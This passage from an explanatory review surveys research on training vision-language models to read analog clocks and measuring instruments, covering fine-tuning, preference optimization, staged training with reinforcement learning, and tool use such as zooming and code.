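Choi and colleagues suggest that the realistic pictures did not beat the plain drawings because the generator moved the hands slightly, which made some labels wrong. This could explain Qwen's results but not Llama's, which were a little better with the realistic pictures.

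More drawings helped only up to a point. Qwen scored 7.1% after training on 12,000 drawings, 17.6% after 100,000 and 18.3% after a million. The last figure matches Qwen's swap-forgiving score in the main results, where its strict score was 16.1%, so the final 900,000 drawings may have added nothing. The match also suggests that the main comparison used a million plain drawings, in which case a far smaller set of photographs improved both models more.

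Photographs contain blur, reflections, odd angles and ornate clock hands, which also occur in the test. Training on photographs therefore prepares a model for the test better than training on clean drawings does, but it may not teach a more general rule. A lack of suitable examples can't fully explain the failures, because training on the same photographs raised Llama's score by 44 points and Qwen's by only 14.

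After the final round of training, Llama correctly read 48.2% of clocks with Arabic numerals and 46.8% of those with Roman numerals. Roman numerals had been the hardest feature in the first round of ClockBench, but about a third of the clocks in TickTockVQA have them. Only 18 clocks in TickTockVQA are mirrored, 12 of them in the test set, and Llama read about a quarter of those 12. Twelve clocks are too few for a reliable score, but the contrast is what we would expect if training mainly repaired the designs it covered.

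Llama also correctly read only 36.2% of clocks without numerals. It probably still used numerals as landmarks, because a model that measured the hands' angles would need numerals only to find the top of the dial.

### Teaching a model to reject the swapped time

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the correct time but does not mark the swapped time as wrong. Choi and colleagues tried to correct this with Swap-DPO, a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to reject.

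The researchers first ran the fine-tuned model on its training photographs. When it gave a clearly wrong time, they used that time as the answer to reject. When it was right or nearly right, they used the time that swapping the hands would give. This produced about 7,000 pairs. For a picture $x$ with true time $y_w$ and rejected time $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

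$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability in a frozen copy made before this stage. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the copy. The loss falls as the ratio of the true time's probability to the rejected time's probability rises relative to the same ratio in the copy.

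Swap-DPO added little. It raised Llama from 45.8% to 46.2%, about 23 more clocks out of 5,247, and Gemma3-12B from 34.2% to 35.3%. Qwen gained more, 2.7 points. As a control, the researchers ran DPO with randomly chosen wrong answers instead of swapped times. This barely changed Llama and Qwen and raised Gemma by 0.8 points, so only Qwen clearly benefited from the swapped times.

Swap-DPO had few detectable swaps to correct. Accepting every swapped answer as correct would have raised the fine-tuned Llama's score by only 2.3 points. Swap-DPO barely reduced that difference, to 2.26 points, while the control reduced it to 2.06.

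Güzelant and colleagues used a similar loss to teach their image generator which hand should get which angle. The loss raised the share of clocks showing the requested time by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on which model read the clocks. This gain is also uncertain, because three training runs of the finished method that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, about as large as the gain itself.

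### Three stages of training

Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B's visual features grouped clocks more by appearance than by time. They designed a training method, TriSCA, to change the features first and then the answers.

The first stage trains only the visual part of the model, on 400,000 sets of three generated images. Each set has an image $a$, an image $p$ showing the same dial state under different conditions, and an image $n$ showing a different state. If $f$ gives the visual features of an image, the loss for one set is

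$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert + m\bigr).$$

The loss is zero once $a$ is closer to $p$ than to $n$ by at least the margin $m$. The margin is larger when the two states are further apart, so the features of 12:00 should end up further from those of 6:00 than from those of 12:01. This stage also trains the model to give the correct reading.

In the second stage, the whole model trains on 200,000 generated images with written solutions. Each solution identifies the pointer, estimates its position on the dial and converts that position to a value.

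The third stage uses reinforcement learning on 1,273 photographs of real dials. The model gives several answers to each picture, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The main part of the reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the answer and the true state, measured the shorter way round on a clock. A perfect answer earns 1. An answer that is off by $\sigma$, a tolerance that the researchers set, earns 0.61, and one that is off by twice as much earns 0.14. A near miss therefore earns more than a wild guess. A small additional reward encourages the right answer format.

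The table shows exact accuracy on the hardest clocks, which had both a changed viewpoint and changed lighting.

| Training stages | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| First only | 7.0% |
| Second only | 5.0% |
| Third only | 1.8% |
| First and second | 11.0% |
| First and third | 7.2% |
| Second and third | 5.6% |
| All three | 20.0% |

Reinforcement learning added 9 points when it followed both earlier stages, and almost nothing otherwise. A likely reason is that it can only strengthen good answers that the model already gives some of the time. The experiment does not show that the graded reward caused the improvement, because it did not test the same stage with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

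After all three stages of training, the model came within a minute of the correct time on 67% of clean clocks, up from 17%, and on 46% of the hardest ones, up from 8%. It also lost a smaller share of its accuracy when the viewpoint and lighting changed. But on the 22% of clean clocks where it was more than five minutes off, its errors still averaged about an hour and three quarters. Training made large errors rarer without making them smaller, which suggests that the model still sometimes misread the hour or swapped the hands.

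On real dials in MeasureBench, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 28.5%, close to the 31.5% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rose by only 3 points on MeasureBench's generated dials and fell slightly on digital displays and on rulers and other straight scales. The improvement on real dials is encouraging, but the third stage of training used photographs of dials, so the improvement is not purely transfer from generated images. Hu and colleagues took those photographs from the web, where some of MeasureBench's photographs also came from, so the two sets may overlap.

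### Rewarding answers instead of copying them

*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* compares two ways to train a model on the same images. The researchers generated 3,900 pictures, 100 for each of 39 instrument designs, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce a given answer, with or without written reasoning from GPT-5.2. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasoning and received a reward if the final value and unit were right.

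| Training | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 14.6% |
| Supervised, answers only | 29.7% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 19.7% |

All three methods made the model much better at reading generated images, which showed new values on the same 39 designs. Both kinds of supervised training made it worse at reading photographs, so it had clearly learned the examples without learning a rule that carries over. Reinforcement learning improved its reading of both, but the gain on photographs was a fifth of the gain on generated images. The gain on photographs was largest for simpler instruments, such as dials with one pointer.

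A reward with partial credit for near misses gave almost the same results (35.3% and 19.6%), which is another reason to doubt that the graded reward was essential to Hu and colleagues' method.

Supervised training can also raise accuracy on photographs. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, training the same Qwen model on 12,000 drawings raised it by only about one point. A few thousand generated pictures may be too few to make a model handle photographs, whatever the training method.

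Two older programs built to read gauges transferred even less well. Both worked on the test images their developers had used, but on MeasureBench's photographs of gauges, one got 8.5% fully right and the other read 4.2% of the values correctly. They failed at different steps, including finding the gauge, locating the pointer and reading the numbers.

### Longer reasoning, zooming and measuring with code

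Some methods improve a model's answers without changing its weights, but allowing more written reasoning did little for the six models tested on MeasureBench. On ClockBench, the reasoning version of Qwen 3-VL scored far below the version that answers directly. More text cannot help a model identify a hand it failed to make out, unless the model also looks at the picture again.

Enlarging a small clock in a picture can help a model read it. *ToolVision* (2026), which describes a way to train models to use image tools, gives the example of a model trying to read a distant clock on a church tower. The model crops the picture to the dial, which is about 50 pixels wide, enlarges the crop to 300 pixels and sharpens it. Enlarging adds no detail, but with patches 16 pixels wide, the dial now spans about 19 patches instead of three. The encoder can then represent the hands separately from the rim.

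A model can also write a program that measures the picture. In *VisualCoding*, Liu, Jin and Li (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for families of visual puzzles such as mazes and jigsaws. The model ran each program on training pictures with known answers, examined the failures and revised the code. On new pictures, the program's answer was final if it passed certain checks. Otherwise the model gave its own answer.

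On TIR-Bench, a set of such puzzles, Gemini scored 48.9% without tools, 62.9% with tools and 76.3% with the tested programs. The corresponding scores on MIRA, another set, were 33.3%, 37.2% and 47.1%. Running the programs automatically worked better than leaving their use up to the model. When Gemini could revise a program's answer, it changed 10 correct answers to wrong ones on TIR-Bench and corrected only four wrong ones.

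These are averages over many kinds of puzzle, so they don't measure how well the method reads clocks. A program can calculate a time from two angles in a few lines, but finding the hands is much harder. The older clock program that looked for straight edges read under 10% of photographed clocks correctly. Liu and colleagues also needed examples with known answers for each family of puzzles, so a program that failed on an unfamiliar kind of clock would need new examples.

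Accurate measurement does not help if the model measures the wrong thing. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested current models on scientific images and gave them tools to enlarge the images and run code. In one task, the models had to find the position of a faint protein spot on a scale. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the pixels and also got it right. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 views of the image, drew guide lines and apparently measured the spot's printed label instead of the spot itself. A model could similarly measure both hands of a clock to within a degree and still mistake the minute hand for the hour hand.

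Across all 161 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, though Claude used tools 3.6 times as often. The best score was 64%, so detailed images are still not easy for recent models, even with tools.

### Current models on ordinary-looking clocks

In results from November 2026, Güzelant and colleagues measured how well large models read undistorted clocks without such tools. On quarter-hour times, GPT-5.6's readings matched the requested time on 71.8% of the generated clocks. Three people scored 75.3% on 100 of these clocks. The human score is below 100% largely because the generator drew some clocks wrongly, so GPT-5.6 was probably close to human accuracy on these times.

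GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did much worse on clocks showing other times, but the test may understate what they can do. The prompt asked for the time with no explanation, and GPT-5.6 could produce at most 512 tokens per clock. In the *Time Wizard* test, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 3,400. Any answer that the limit cut off would have counted as wrong.

Asking about each hand separately may also help. In Cazzaniga's main study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reported where each hand pointed, and they agreed on nearly all the dials. But they only had to agree on a category, such as "correct" or "10:10", that allowed errors of several minutes. They were also newer models reading different pictures.

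### More data or a separate repair for each distortion

These results may mean that models need only more and better data. Training on photographs raised Llama's accuracy more than thirtyfold and nearly removed the disadvantage of Roman numerals. The best ClockBench score has also risen quickly, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of that rise came from training on clocks. If data is the only problem, GPT-4.1 kept swapping the clock hands after training because 300 examples were too few.

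The other interpretation is that each new distortion needs its own fix. Fu and colleagues lean toward this view, arguing that adding examples for each new case does not scale. Two results support them. Supervised training improved performance on generated instruments but worsened it on real ones, and models that learned to read ordinary synthetic clocks still failed on clocks with thin hands.

In older research on image classifiers, training on altered pictures sometimes helped with other alterations and sometimes didn't. Training on restyled pictures made ResNet-50 more resistant to many kinds of image damage absent from its training, but a network trained on eight kinds of altered picture still failed on a new type of noise. Whether a repair carries over seems to depend on whether the training removes a shortcut that causes several failures. For clocks, training on hands of every thickness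 might keep a model from swapping the hour and minute hands on many new designs, because thickness would no longer identify the hour hand. Adding only arrow-tipped hands might just lead the model to memorise a second appearance.

In the studies so far, training reliably corrects a model's errors on the kinds of clock it includes in large numbers. Performance on other kinds also improves somewhat, especially when the training images are varied. How much the improvement carries over is unknown, because none of these studies trained a current model on several distortions and tested it on one deliberately left out.

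For clocks, the difference may soon matter little in practice. Fu and colleagues expect companies to make their models read clocks reliably, and they call further training the most economical approach for such a simple task. A program can draw a clock with any hands, showing any time, and label it correctly. The researchers are concerned about medical images and driving, where developers cannot so easily produce examples of every unusual case.
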